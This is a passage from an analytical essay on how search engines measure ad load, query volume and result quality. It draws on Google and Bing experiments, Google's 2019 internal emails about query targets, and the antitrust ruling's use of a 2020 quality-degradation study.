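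The example assumes that the learned effect is larger than the direct one. That can't be typical at Google, where Hohnhold and colleagues report that learned effects are often much smaller than direct ones. Learning will usually turn a gain into a loss only if the direct gain is modest or the learned effect is unusually strong.

The learning is also slow. Their studies usually ran for about three months, and according to internal slides from Google (2023), released as an exhibit in the antitrust case, the effect takes weeks to become visible.

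### Google's cuts in ad load

The learning was unusually strong on phones. Over two years, Google made a series of launches that cut the ad load on its mobile search pages by about 50%. One launch was extended to another 10% of traffic each week for ten weeks, which allowed a further check on the theory. In each batch of users, the click rate on ads jumped as soon as the weaker ads disappeared and then kept climbing. Differences between the batches reflected how long the users in each had been learning.

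Hohnhold and colleagues are not quite consistent about what this did to revenue. They describe a substantial short-term loss and a neutral long-term effect in the introduction to their paper. But they estimated that the long-term change "would be a net positive" in a later passage, which the pseudonymous blogger Gwern quotes in *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*. The company's own researchers made this forecast, and they give no later revenue figures to compare it with. Still, Google gave up a lot of immediate income based on the forecast, which suggests that its managers trusted the method.

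Google's slides also describe Melting Pot, a set of changes to the ad auction that cut the ad load dramatically. Revenue per thousand searches fell a long way at first and recovered after several weeks, while "revenue recovery" took several months. People also searched about 0.4% more. With searches rising, total revenue should have recovered before revenue per search, so "revenue recovery" may mean the point at which Google had earned back what it had lost. That point would also come later in the invented example. The slides don't date Melting Pot or connect it to the cuts on phones.

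In Melting Pot, Google cut the ad load by raising β, the "blindness" term in its auction formula. A higher β pushes ads down the page or off it, and raises the price that the remaining advertisers pay. Google acknowledges in the slides that these two effects can't be separated. Higher prices could therefore have made up some of the lost revenue, but they would have taken effect at once, so they don't easily explain a recovery that took weeks. People clicking more is the better explanation, unless advertisers were also slowly raising their bids.

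Running a three-month study for every change is impractical, so Hohnhold and colleagues built a model that predicts the learned effect from measures of ad quality available in a short test. Each study supplied only one data point, so they kept the model simple to avoid fitting noise. Google then used the predictions in its overall evaluation criterion for ads. The model worked for a fairly large class of changes to the ads system, but the effects of changes to the page's appearance were much harder to predict. Researchers at Yale and Google later used a similar idea in a theoretical auction model, in which a user's click rate depends on the quality of earlier ads, according to PPC Land's *Google research shows ad auction model shift*.

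### Users who leave and other gaps

A click rate covers only people who are still searching. If extra ads drive someone to another search engine, the calculation omits both that person and the revenue they would have brought. Gwern points out that Hohnhold and colleagues don't report how many users the ads drove away or how much less the others searched. The extra searches after Melting Pot suggest a real but small effect. Leaving it out makes heavy advertising look less harmful than it is, so the case for Google's cut in mobile ads was probably stronger than it looked from the click rates.

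The music service Pandora ran a longer experiment, lasting 21 months. Heavier advertising reduced listening and caused more people to leave, and the effects after a year could be more than double those at two months.

Long tests can also mislead, because people who clear their cookies drop out of the group that Google is following. Over three months, the group is increasingly made up of people who don't clear them. Researchers at Microsoft warn in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* that problems like this may affect the results more than the change being tested does. Hohnhold and colleagues answer that ad quality reliably predicted the learned effects, and there is no obvious reason why it should predict errors caused by lost cookies. They also found that larger changes produced larger effects. These are good arguments, but they support the direction of the effect better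 than its exact size.

The method also doesn't account for advertisers, who may change their bids when Google sells fewer places. Willingness to click on ads is itself a proxy for satisfaction, although Google describes the learned effect as a measure of quality that comes "directly from users", with no proxy involved. This willingness might increase because the ads have become more useful, or because people have stopped noticing which links are ads. Even a perfect version of the method would find the ad load that earns Google the most over time, which may be well above what users would choose, especially if few of them are likely to leave.

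### Bing's fixed space for ads

Bing dealt with the same temptation more simply, by holding the average screen space for ads fixed. Its engineers wanted to let advertisers add links under an ad to particular parts of their sites. In an A/B test, the links raised revenue but made the measures of user engagement worse, probably because the ads were taller.

Bing then showed fewer ads per query to make up for the extra height. For example, if the links increased the average space filled by ads from 200 pixels per page to 250, showing a fifth fewer ads would bring it back to 200. After this adjustment, the links still brought in tens of millions of dollars more a year, and the effect on users was neutral. Bing could now be fairly confident that the links were worth having, because the pages it was comparing gave ads the same amount of space on average.

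With a rule like this, an ordinary-length test is enough to get an answer, whereas Google had to wait months. But someone still has to decide how much space to give ads, because a test that holds space constant can't show how much is right. The rule also doesn't distinguish an irrelevant ad from a high bidder from a useful ad of the same size, so it can't prevent the blindness that irrelevant ads cause.

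### Later experiments

The clearest recent evidence comes from an Android app store in an Asian country, where advertisers pay when someone installs their app. In *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets*, Rashid and Yoganarasimhan (2026) randomly assigned about five million users to see between one and six ads above the organic search results. The store had previously shown one. The experiment began in September 2023 and ran for 66 days.

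| Ads per search | Revenue per user (one ad = 100) | Installs per user | Share of users searching on an average day | Searches per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3.19 | 4.95% | 5.14 |
| 2 | 116 | 3.15 | 4.92% | 5.16 |
| 3 | 125 | 3.13 | 4.89% | 5.30 |
| 4 | 130 | 3.10 | 4.87% | 5.31 |
| 5 | 138 | 3.06 | 4.85% | 5.28 |
| 6 | 143 | 3.03 | 4.84% | 5.31 |

With six ads, people installed 5% fewer apps and were 2.2% less likely to search on a given day, but they made 3.3% more searches in total. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan think the ads pushed the right app out of sight and made people search again, and compare this to the Bing bug. A company that judged the change by searches and revenue would have chosen six ads.

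It might also have been right, at least about the money. To wipe out a 43% gain, the six-ad group's revenue would have to fall by 30%, and nothing in the results comes close to that. Daily use kept falling in the groups with four or more ads, and 66 days is short compared with Pandora's experiment, but doubling a 2.2% loss would barely reduce the profit. The store has over 70% of its market and started from a single ad, so it could add more ads than most companies could before people left. Google's mobile cut shows that a company can have too many ads for its own good, but it doesn't show that every company does.

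Extra ads didn't raise revenue for every query, even in the short term. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan took the 10,000 queries that produced the most installs from ads and split them into thirds by how often people who saw the top ad installed the app. In the highest third, revenue rose steeply with each added ad. In the lowest third, extra ads brought in no more revenue, and showing three or four reduced it, apparently because they drew attention away from the first ad without earning enough themselves. Installs fell by similar proportions in all three groups, so in the lowest third the extra ads made the page worse for users without earning the store any more money.

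Ads can also help people. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads* describes a 2017 experiment by Navdeep Sahni and Charles Zhang on a widely used American search engine. The search engine cut the average number of ads above the organic results from 1 to 0.83. Its ad revenue fell, but total clicks did not change significantly, and users who saw more ads said they were more satisfied. The change was small and started from a low level, so we can learn little from it about pages with four ads at the top. On social media, ads interrupt users rather than answer a request. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues argue in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (2026) that platforms there may rely on ads partly because users react more strongly to being charged money than to seeing more ads.

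For *Evaluating for the Long Term* (2026), Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues asked 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities how often short tests get the direction of a long-term effect wrong. Most thought that such reversals were rare and that the published literature exaggerates them because they make better stories. The experts named exceptions, including changes to content quality and aggressive attempts to make money from players of online games. They also warned that short-term revenue may be a poor guide to long-term revenue where a company can trade revenue against engagement, as it can with ads. Few platforms have run enough long experiments to know how common the exceptions are.

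Rashid and Yoganarasimhan then built a program that chooses the number of ads for each query separately, and the app store tried it on about 20 million users for 22 days. It showed 3.1 ads per search on average and earned about as much as showing five ads every time, with about 3% more installs. But the program scores each option only by its recent revenue and installs, so it can't account for people who slowly stop using the store. The store kept another 10% of users on fixed numbers of ads throughout the trial. Following those groups for a year or two would be one way to find out whether people do slowly stop using it.

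## Google's dispute over query targets in 2019

Google's ads team could raise revenue per query by changing the ads or the auction, but the number of queries depended mostly on other teams. In early 2019, queries and ad revenue fell behind Google's forecasts, and executives from ads, search and the Chrome browser spent months arguing about how much the other teams should help.

Their emails later became exhibits in the antitrust case. They are strong evidence of what people proposed at the time, since they weren't written for a court. But the public has only the threads that came up in the case, and the published copies omit most of the percentages. The testimony came more than four years later, and the main witness, Ben Gomes, who was head of search in 2019, appeared for Google.

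### A goal of 2% more commercial queries

One of Google's goals for 2019 was to increase commercial queries by 2%. A query counts as commercial if an advertiser is willing to advertise on it and Google thinks a user is willing to click. Dischler, who ran search ads, gave this definition in a deposition that a government lawyer later read in court (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Public Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 5 (Afternoon Session)*, 2023). He also confirmed that Google had a project called Mercury to increase these queries.

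In the first week of February, three leaders of the search team argued about the query target by email. The exchange, *Getting ridiculous* (Gomes, Fox and Thakur, 2019), began with a different request from Google's finance staff, who wanted the team to aim for two million more daily desktop users in the United States and one million more in Germany. Shashi Thakur, who led much of search engineering, refused. He wrote that the ads team could adjust a model until it delivered a given revenue figure, but that he had no such control over how many people used Google.

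The 2% goal raised a harder problem because the search team was trying to make *journeys*, its word for tasks such as Anna's hunt for shoes, more efficient. Thakur compared search to a shopping mall in which each shop is a journey, each product a shopper looks at is a query, and each purchase is an ad click. He wanted people to visit the mall often and for many different reasons. He also wanted each visit to a shop to be quick, which might mean that the shopper looked at fewer products and bought less. Thakur was sure that people would come back more often as a result and that queries and ad clicks would eventually grow, but he gave no figures.

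He concluded that the team could not "finely optimize for queries unless we abandon work on efficient journeys". The formula that Kohavi and colleagues used at Bing shows why, with journeys in place of sessions:

queries = daily users × journeys per daily user × queries per journey

If better results cut the number of queries per journey by 10%, the team would have to raise journeys per user by 13% to end the year with 2% more queries from the same number of users. If it left the results unchanged, it would need to raise journeys per user by only 2%.

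The search team wanted to switch to journeys per daily user for its own use, although Thakur said the metric was new and still in development. Like Bing's sessions per user, it doesn't rise when people run extra queries on the same task. But it can fail to reflect a drop in how often people return, because someone who stays away isn't counted as a daily user that day.

Nick Fox, the head of product for search, had more sympathy for the ads team. He compared Google to a factory in which the ads team was responsible for the price of the goods and the search team for the quantity. The ads team felt it was doing all it could about price while the search team neglected quantity, and Fox agreed. Even so, his instinct was that the search team had the right approach. He wrote that the ads team's methods had produced strong revenue growth but also "2.5 screens of ads" on phones. Google had roughly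 halved its average ad load on phones a few years earlier.

Fox suggested a way to keep the 2% goal. He believed that the ads team had never promised an overall rise in revenue per thousand queries, but had promised a set of changes and added up their effects. This separated the team's work from everything else that moved the figure. Fox argued that Search could do the same with commercial queries and not count changes that made journeys more efficient. Thakur objected that both kinds of change affected the same users of the same product. Fox's scheme would also have counted a change that prompted people to resume an old shopping search towards the goal, but not one that found them the right shoes sooner.

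Thakur admitted that the 2% figure was based on a sense of the opportunity, and that nobody had worked out which projects would add up to it.

Google eventually removed the 2019 figure from its published goals for an unrelated reason. Ellen West, a colleague, feared that it would leak and create expectations among investors. In the version for staff, the company promised a better experience for people with commercial queries and a greater variety of journeys. Thakur was pleased, but he still planned an internal goal that included query growth by 2021. Dischler was unhappy that the 2019 figure was gone.

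### The code yellow

Google declares a *code yellow* when a problem needs urgent attention. Dischler and a colleague declared one for search revenue on 5 February 2019. *Search revenue code yellow* (Fisher and Dischler, 2019) lists three causes. Query growth was well behind the forecast, particularly on desktop computers, and Chrome might be partly responsible. The ads team was launching its revenue-raising changes slightly later than the year before. Some advertisers and industries, including car makers and American financial services, were weak.

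Dischler asked the search and Chrome teams to urgently find out what was wrong with queries. Darin Fisher of Chrome suspected Microsoft's Edge browser and the spread of Windows 10, especially after holiday computer sales. If he was right, Google was losing queries because people had bought new computers, and the quality of its results had little to do with it. Dischler also wrote that Google prided itself on not asking its teams to worry about revenue, so he wanted the message kept within a small group.

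Fox warned Gomes and Thakur that such requests could be the "new reality" of their jobs. Gomes replied that he tended to agree with Thakur that they were "getting too close to the money". He was willing to help investigate the lost queries but not the lost revenue. He worried that they were thinking only about growth, but said he could be persuaded either way. He testified in court that he wrote the email out of frustration with how Google was setting one particular goal, and that the ads team also wanted to keep users for the long term.

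The code yellow was to end once revenue had met the forecast for at least a week and the planned revenue launches were on track. Neither condition required queries to recover. In the seventh week, the ads team announced that it had met both conditions. *the man who killed google search* (2024), a critical article by the technology writer Ed Zitron, dates the announcement to 22 March. The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* puts it in mid-March, but Zitron's date fits better because the seventh week after 5 February began on 19 March.

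Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of ads, wrote to Gomes that "heroic RPM engineering" had solved the immediate revenue problem. RPM is revenue per thousand queries, so Google had made up the shortfall by earning more from each search. Raghavan didn't explain how. More ads, higher prices and more relevant ads would all have raised RPM, but with very different effects on users. But queries were still weak, and he warned that Google would badly miss its plan for the year without "drastic steps on the query side".

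### Gomes's unsent reply

Gomes took this to mean that his team hadn't done enough, and was annoyed. He drafted a reply and sent it to Fox and Thakur first. He wrote that Google could "increase queries quite easily in the short term in user negative ways" and gave three examples. It could turn off spelling correction, so that people who mistyped had to type again. It could turn off improvements to the ranking, which would have much the same effect as the Bing bug. Or it could cover the page with refinements, suggested narrower searches that submit a new query when clicked.

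He wrote that if the company wanted to go that way, it should discuss it. He also warned that using queries as a launch metric would have a "subtly bad effect" even if Google decided against all the bad ideas.

This could happen without anyone proposing to switch off spelling correction. Suppose a company tests a hundred changes meant to help users and prefers the ones that increase the number of queries. Some will do so because people find search more useful, and others because people have to search twice. Over several years, the company would keep too many of the second kind.

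Gomes testified in October 2023, according to the record of the US District Court for the District of Columbia, that he did not believe he had ever sent the reply to Raghavan. He said he had been listing "things that we would never do". He agreed that a search engine can often improve its results in ways that reduce queries, and said this was why he had never liked queries as a measure of growth.

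He was less convincing when he said that Google had "no way of growing queries directly" except by doing a better job, because his own draft listed three ways. He may have meant that Google had no acceptable way, which would fit the rest of his evidence. In the draft he also complained that most of the search team's new staff had gone to projects aimed at growth, leaving too few for research. In court he called this an overstatement and said that those projects tried to increase searching by meeting more of people's needs.

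Critics have since returned to his third example. Near Media's *Is Google's engagement-hacking masking stalled growth?* argues that refinements now do cover Google's pages, whereas the same kind of click on Amazon or Yelp narrows the results without creating a new query. It cites data showing that the average desktop user made 10.4% more searches in May 2024 than a year earlier. This is weak evidence of a plan, because a refinement can save someone typing and people may search more for many reasons. The author doesn't believe that Google is deliberately making its results worse, only that counting queries gives it a reason to.

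### Counting needs instead of queries

After the code yellow, the search and ads teams agreed on a different metric. The Star reported that Gomes and Raghavan settled this at a meeting, but Gomes told the court he didn't know whether it happened in a meeting or some other way. The new metric counts *semantic user needs*, or SUNs. A SUN is a group of queries with similar meanings that a user makes in a single visit. If someone searches for "costume" and then "Halloween costume", Google counts two queries but one need. A search for a restaurant in Washington would be a second need.

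This measure is close to the count of tasks that Kohavi and colleagues had wanted at Bing but found too difficult. Anna's evening shows how it differs from the other measures, assuming the software groups all her shoe searches together and treats each session as a visit.

| | Queries | Distinct queries | Sessions | Semantic user needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's evening as it happened | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
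| The first link is the right one | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| She gives up on the shoes at 19:02 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| She gives up at 19:02 and tries "stability running shoes" the next morning | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The advantage, as the first two rows show, is that Google no longer gets a higher score for making Anna search three times for the same shoes. Gomes said the number of needs should rise as Google becomes useful for more things, even if the number of queries falls.

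The third row shows that the metric doesn't measure whether she found anything. In the fourth, her failure raises both the count and the number of sessions. When the government's lawyer called SUNs a stand-in for the user's experience, Gomes replied that they measured how useful Google was for a variety of needs. He did not claim that they showed whether a search had succeeded. The result also depends on the grouping software. If it treated running shoes and stability shoes as different needs, rewording the query would again raise the count.

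The lawyer also suggested to Gomes that 78% of Google's revenue came from needs that took only one or two queries. Gomes didn't know the figure or remember the presentation the lawyer showed him. If it's correct, Google earns little from people who search again and again for the same thing. But two queries may be one failed search and one retry, as happened in the Bing case, so we can't tell from the figure how much Google earns from retries.

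It is unclear when Google began to use SUNs. Google's *2019 Commercial OKR* (2019), a set of slides for an internal presentation on 26 April, gave Project Mercury the goal of increasing commercial *visits*. The slides warn that short-term query growth that is bad for users is easy to produce. They call for "church/state separation" between search and ads, especially in ranking, and describe revenue as "a motivator, not a decider". But the search and ads teams were to work together from the start on new features such as job listings, so that ads could follow sooner. Within a week, the ads team was again asking for more queries.

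### A Chrome change that lowered query volume

In *Important SQV Update*, Dischler (2019) asked colleagues whether Google should undo an improvement to Chrome because it had reduced the number of searches. ("SQV" appears to stand for search query volume.) The change had been live for seven months and affected the omnibox, the bar at the top of the browser where people type both web addresses and searches. The emails don't describe it fully, but they mention website icons and whether a page's title should come before its address, so it probably altered the suggestions that appear as people type. If these suggestions make it easier to go straight to a website, people will search less.

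Every team involved, including ads, had approved the change before its launch, and queries fell by as much as they had expected. By the end of April 2019, with revenue short, executives were discussing a rollback. The Chrome team had already tested one by removing the change for a small group of users. Queries rose in that group, and some of the users complained on Reddit, thinking it was a bug.

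Anil Sabharwal, the head of Chrome, had been willing to go ahead with the rollback but now wanted to hold off. He wrote that everyone agreed it would be worse for users. It would also have coincided with Google's annual developer conference and might have brought bad publicity. His team had found other ways to raise queries, including showing new kinds of search suggestions and placing searches higher in the list. He believed these would add more queries than a rollback would recover.

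Fox agreed that users were better off with the change, but he doubted that it mattered much to their experience of Chrome. He thought Google could do more for the browser by spending the lost revenue on something else. His argument is reasonable if the harm was small. Neither man offered a measurement of the harm, although they had one for queries.

Dischler wanted the queries back, whether through the rollback or some other change. Sabharwal proposed waiting about two weeks before deciding on the rollback at a meeting. On 3 May, Dischler asked for a faster answer. Google was short of its planned queries and revenue, the sales team was about to miss its quota for a second straight quarter, and he expected the share price to suffer. The search team was already rushing out a new mobile layout that would bring in much more revenue, but this wouldn't be enough. He asked whether they should reconsider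 the rollback or find "scrappy tactical tweaks" that would certainly increase queries, such as more space around the search box on Chrome's new-tab page. He also wrote that he was proud of Google's "pure approach" and had not pushed harder because he didn't want to poison any team's culture.

The emails end there, without showing whether Google undid the change. Sabharwal's messages do show an effect on his team. He conceded that, in hindsight, they probably would have delayed the improvement until other launches could offset the lost queries. He had also told his staff to prioritize work that was good for both users and query volume. This is very close to the subtle effect Gomes had predicted, because a change that everyone considered better for users would have had to wait for another that made people search more.

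Sabharwal wrote that at least some of the query shortfall came from the forecast. If so, a rollback would have made the browser worse partly to meet a prediction that was too high.

### Google's denial and its critics

When the emails became public in 2023, Google spokesperson Peter Schottenfels said that the company's organic results "are not affected by our ads systems" or by the ads it shows for a query. In a 2024 reply to Zitron's article, Google repeated that its ads systems don't affect organic results and cited testimony from Dischler that the organic search team works independently and takes no data from the ads team to rank results. Zitron's answer, *In Response To Google*, said that even if the ads systems don't affect the results, the people in charge of ads had pushed the search team around.

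Both statements can be true. Google's denial rules out, for example, a ranking program that promotes a page because its owner buys ads, but it doesn't address whether concern about revenue could influence which ranking changes Google launches. The emails show that executives pressed for more queries and proposed at least one step that they knew would be worse for users, but not that Google worsened its ranking to make people search more. Some critics claimed more than this evidence supports. In Gizmodo's *New Google Trial Docs May Explain Why Search Sucks So Bad Now*, for example, Kyle Morse of the Tech Oversight Project said that Google had degraded search to squeeze money from advertisers and consumers.

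Zitron pointed to a broad ranking update that Google released in March 2019, during the code yellow. The analytics company Sistrix found that 75% of the websites that gained from it had lost out in updates the year before, which Zitron took as a sign that Google had reversed earlier improvements. Google called the claim "baseless speculation" and said that the update was designed to improve results. The same pattern would also appear if the earlier updates had demoted some good websites and Google was correcting the mistake. A trade journalist whom Zitron cites noticed that the update resembled a rollback but thought a real one was highly unlikely. No published email connects the update to the code yellow.

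Megan Gray made a more serious accusation in a 2023 opinion piece for Wired, writing that Google secretly replaced people's queries with more profitable ones billions of times a day. Wired withdrew the article. Pixel Envy's *The Utility of Google Search Was Sacrificed for Ad Growth* notes that, as far as its author could tell, nobody proved these claims in court. The 2019 emails don't support them either, since the executives argued about how many searches people made and never discussed secretly changing queries.

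## Google's 2020 study of worse results and the antitrust ruling

In the 2019 emails, executives argue about queries and revenue without any estimate of what worse results would cost Google. The company measured this in 2020 with an experiment that deliberately weakened some of the largest components of its ranking system for about three months.

Judge Mehta describes the study in a single paragraph of his August 2024 opinion for the US District Court for the District of Columbia. He names two of the components, Navboost and Synonyms. Navboost measures how often users click a particular page for a particular query, according to call notes released by the Department of Justice. Synonyms lets a search for "running shoes" also find pages about trainers. Weakening these components lowered Google's information satisfaction score by one point, and global search revenue fell by 0.66% to 0.99%.

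The paragraph has no redactions, but it omits how many users took part, whether they searched more or less, and whether revenue was still falling when the experiment ended. It also leaves unclear whether the range from 0.66% to 0.99% is a margin of error or the spread of several estimates.

Both the drop in quality and the revenue figures come from one page of a government exhibit, UPX1082. Michael Whinston, an economist who testified for the government, described the experiment in court. Mehta used Nayak's Wikipedia example to equate a one-point drop with losing twice the information on the site. This comparison may overstate the damage, because if Google dropped Wikipedia, other pages would still answer many of the same questions. That is presumably why Nayak put the loss at only half a point.

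Mehta concluded that a significant drop in quality "would not result in a significant loss of revenues". He also recorded Nayak's warning that the relationship might not stay linear, and that Google could lose a lot more traffic if it made search much worse.

About a hundred pages later, in its legal analysis, the court cites the same study as showing that Google "would not lose search revenue" if it significantly reduced quality. The figures don't support this stronger claim, because revenue did fall. Google took in more than $146 billion from advertising in 2021, and 0.66% to 0.99% of that is roughly $1 billion to $1.4 billion a year.

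### From worse results to monopoly power

In American antitrust law, a company has monopoly power if it can control prices or exclude competition. One way to prove this is to show that it profitably raised prices well above the competitive level. People don't pay to use Google, so the nearest equivalent to raising prices is making the product worse. Mehta reasoned that a company able to do this "without concern of losing consumers" has the same kind of power as one that can raise prices at will. A company with strong rivals would lose customers if it did either.

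Mehta combined the study with Google's admission that it doesn't consider whether users will go to other specific search providers when it changes its search engine. The full statement is milder, because Google also said it recognised that users would get their information elsewhere if it failed to satisfy them. Mehta compared Google's conduct to that of Microsoft, which had set the price of Windows without considering its rivals' prices. In that earlier case, an appeals court thought a company without a monopoly couldn't have done this.

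The comparison with prices is imperfect. A monopolist raises its price because it makes more money that way, but Google made less money in this experiment. Lower quality would increase profit only if it saved more than the lost revenue or came with something else that earned more, such as extra ads. The opinion doesn't estimate any savings.

It also doesn't show how much revenue a search engine with strong competition would have lost. Bing's deliberate test of worse rankings gives a rough idea, since Bing has always had a far smaller market share than Google. Users in the test searched on only a third of one percent fewer days over 47 days. The two experiments measured quality differently, but the Bing result suggests that people react slowly to worse results even when the search engine has no monopoly.

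An experiment of this kind can also miss some consequences of a general decline. If Google got worse for everyone, people would complain to each other and newspapers would write about it. Apple, which makes Google the default search engine on its phones, might reconsider. None of this happens when a limited group of users gets worse results for three months.

These are good reasons to treat the study as weak evidence of monopoly power, but the ruling didn't depend on it. Mehta called the government's direct evidence limited, and he rejected its argument that Google's weaker privacy protections showed monopoly power. He found that Google's 89.2% share of general searches and the obstacles facing new competitors "easily" established monopoly power. Those obstacles included the cost of building a search engine, Google's control of the preset positions, its brand and its store of user data.

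Mehta also did not find that Google had worsened its organic results to make money, only that it could afford to. Google said in its post-trial brief, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Court Document Says Search Quality Continues To Improve* (2024), that its search quality had continuously improved. Mehta agreed that Google was the best search engine in the country. High quality is compatible with monopoly power, because a dominant company can have good reasons to keep improving its product.

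### Ryan Moulton's objections

In May 2025, the Google engineer Ryan Moulton complained on X that the court had misunderstood his work. He wrote that he had set up the experiments himself. Search Engine Roundtable, which collected his posts, says he had worked on Google's ranking algorithms for over 18 years. He was defending his employer and, unlike Nayak, wasn't under oath, but few people could know more about how the experiments worked.

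His main claim was that people attempt fewer tasks when results are worse and more when they are better. He said he had measured this himself, but the opinion gives no count of tasks to check it against. The fall in revenue fits his claim, and so does the eventual fall in sessions per user in Bing's test. But queries per session rose in that test from the first day. Moulton acknowledged that short-term and long-term measures of usage can move in opposite directions. He also said that needing more searches and more time to do the same thing is a drawback, and that Google tries to count it as one.

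Moulton thought the judge had mistaken large numbers for small ones. When someone asked whether Mehta had treated 1% as basically zero, Moulton agreed that he seemed to have done so. Moulton is right that such numbers are large by the standards of search experiments. Google's test of a 400-millisecond delay, which the company took seriously enough to publish, reduced searches by about 0.6%. A billion dollars a year is also a strong incentive to keep quality up. But Mehta was asking whether the threat of losing users to competitors constrained Google, and a loss that is large in dollars can still be too small to show that competitors are a serious threat.

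He also had a statistical objection. The ratio of growth to quality compares two very noisy quantities, he wrote, so the correlation "substantially understates the underlying effects". This can happen if Google plots many ranking experiments on a chart, with the change in the raters' score along the bottom and the change in usage up the side. The raters judge only a sample of queries, so part of each change in the score is chance. These errors flatten the line that best fits the points:

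measured slope = true slope × V / (V + E)

V is the variance of the real changes in quality, and E is the variance of the errors. If they are equal, the line will be half as steep as it should be, and a true loss of 2% will appear to be a loss of 1%.

A single randomized experiment doesn't have this bias. Noise in its revenue figures makes the result less certain, but is as likely to exaggerate the loss as to understate it. Mehta describes one experiment, although he writes that the drop in quality "correlated with" the fall in revenue, and Nayak talked about a relationship that might not stay linear. Moulton's objection is serious if the published range came from a line fitted to many experiments, but much weaker if it came from comparing two groups of users.

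Moulton said that search and ads were so strictly separated that he never learned how his own experiments affected revenue and was told only about "other metrics unrelated to money". This is believable for an engineer in his position, but his claim that people in search don't see revenue numbers at all is too broad. The 2019 emails show that the heads of search knew about the revenue shortfall and argued about how much to help. Someone at Google must also have calculated the revenue effect of the 2020 study, because it appears in the exhibit.

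The separation also weakens his claim about large numbers. The data he had seen measured usage, and he posted a slide that he said showed enormous user growth from better ranking. The court's figure measured revenue. Worse search results could reduce usage a lot but revenue only a little, in which case he and Mehta could both be right about the numbers they saw.

He found it "Kafka-esque" that the court had used experiments meant to improve the product to argue that Google had no incentive to improve it. His complaint is fair with respect to motives, since Google would learn less about what makes search good if it feared that every such test would end up in court. But a well-intended test can still show that users have few alternatives.

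### Google without European news

A later experiment shows that usage and revenue do not always change together. From 14 November 2024 to 31 January 2025, Google removed the websites of European press publishers from its search results for 1% of users in eight countries: Belgium, Croatia, Denmark, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. It also removed them from Google News and from Discover, its feed of suggested articles. Another 1% of users formed the control group. The test covered 13,409 web domains, according to Google's own report, *EU 2025 Report on the value of news content* (Liu, 2025).

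| Final four weeks | Change against control | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users of web search | −0.77% | −0.97% to −0.58% |
| Search ad revenue | +0.02% | −0.48% to +0.52% |
| Daily users of Discover | −5.47% | −5.77% to −5.16% |
| Discover ad revenue | −2.03% | −3.16% to −0.91% |
| Ad revenue across all Google properties | −0.03% | −0.49% to +0.43% |

The number of daily search users fell for over a month before levelling off. If revenue had fallen in proportion, the loss would have been 0.77%, which is outside the interval for search ad revenue. Liu suggests that people used Google less for news but kept using it for commercial searches. This makes sense because most of Google's queries earn no ad revenue. A company can make its results worse for these queries without immediately affecting its income.

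The effect might come later. Google's chief economist once explained that the company answers questions about ancient history so that people will also use it to buy frying pans, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). By the same logic, people who stop using Google for news might eventually shop elsewhere too. The experiment showed no sign of this in eleven weeks, but that is a short time for shopping habits to change.

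Google had an interest in finding that news added nothing to its ad revenue, because that result strengthened its position in negotiations with publishers. A 2019 European copyright directive gave press publishers new rights over longer previews of their articles, and Google was paying for licences that covered more than 4,400 publications. Regulators and publishers had asked for data on what news was worth to the company, and Google had said in 2024 that it would study the question to guide future negotiations.

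The experiment was carefully designed. Google first ran a test with no visible changes to check that the two groups were alike, kept the same users in each group, and waited until the trends in search users, search revenue and Discover revenue were flat. A weaker point is that Google used ad revenue to measure "true economic value", which gives no weight to the users it lost. The interval also allows for a loss of nearly half a percent, which could be a lot of money.

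A company that watches only revenue would have different incentives under the conditions of the Bing bug and Google's two experiments. The bug raised revenue, so the company would have a reason to make its results worse. Revenue didn't respond in the European test, so the company would have no financial reason to keep the news or to remove it. Even a small saving, such as the cost of the licences, could then lead it to remove the news.

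In the 2020 study, revenue fell when results got worse, but only slightly. A change that only made the ranking worse would therefore fail a revenue test, but a redesign that did the same damage would pass if it also brought in 3% more from ads. This incentive is much weaker than the one the Bing bug created, but it could still lead to worse results if a company kept making such trades.

It isn't clear why revenue rose during the bug but fell in Google's study. The bug probably made the results much worse and so sent more people to the ads. Google's study also lasted three months, which gave people time to start searching less. Revenue in the study may have risen in the first week before it fell, but the opinion gives only one result for the whole period.

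### How readily people switch

Worse results may have little effect on revenue because dissatisfied people don't leave. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, studied this with 2,354 American desktop users, 96% of whom did most of their searching on Google. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, and the researchers randomly assigned them to groups.

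In one group, people had to choose a search engine and then got help setting it up. Only 1.1% of the Google users chose Bing. This suggests that the effort of changing a setting isn't what keeps most people on Google.

The researchers offered another group money to use Bing for two weeks. For $10, 58% of the Google users accepted. After the two weeks, they had to choose again, and a third of those who had switched stayed with Bing. Of those who stayed, 64% said Bing was better than they had expected. Many Google users apparently stay because they think the alternative is worse than it is, so they might put up with a decline at Google that would drive away better-informed users.

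A third group got $10 to change their preset search engine to Bing for two days, with no reminder to change it back. Among those who accepted, Bing's share of use fell to 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. When the researchers asked those still using Bing why they hadn't switched back, 35% said they preferred it, but 44% said they had forgotten or were too lazy. All of them would appear in a search engine's logs as returning users, so sessions per user can't fully separate satisfied users from those who haven't got round to leaving.

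In the most direct test of quality, the browser extension reversed the order of the organic results on the first page, so that the top result came last, for some of the people being paid to try Bing. These people rated Bing's relevance and overall quality significantly lower, but its market share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. The standard error was 2.9, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 9 points to a small rise. Allcott and colleagues conclude that users respond at most moderately to quality, and cite Mehta's account of the 2020 study as similar evidence.

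These people should have been easy for Bing to lose, since they already knew Google and could go back to it. Dissatisfied Google users would have to try a search engine that most of them don't know and expect to be worse, so they may be even slower to leave. The experiment didn't test this directly, because it didn't make Google's results worse. It also left out phones, where Google's lead is larger, and its participants were richer and better educated than the average American.

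The researchers have links to both sides. Microsoft supplied data, and three of the five had worked at its research division. Matthew Gentzkow had been a litigation consultant for Google. Gentzkow and Hunt Allcott have since filed a brief in the appeal, and Tobias Salz has joined a separate one.

### The remedies and the appeals

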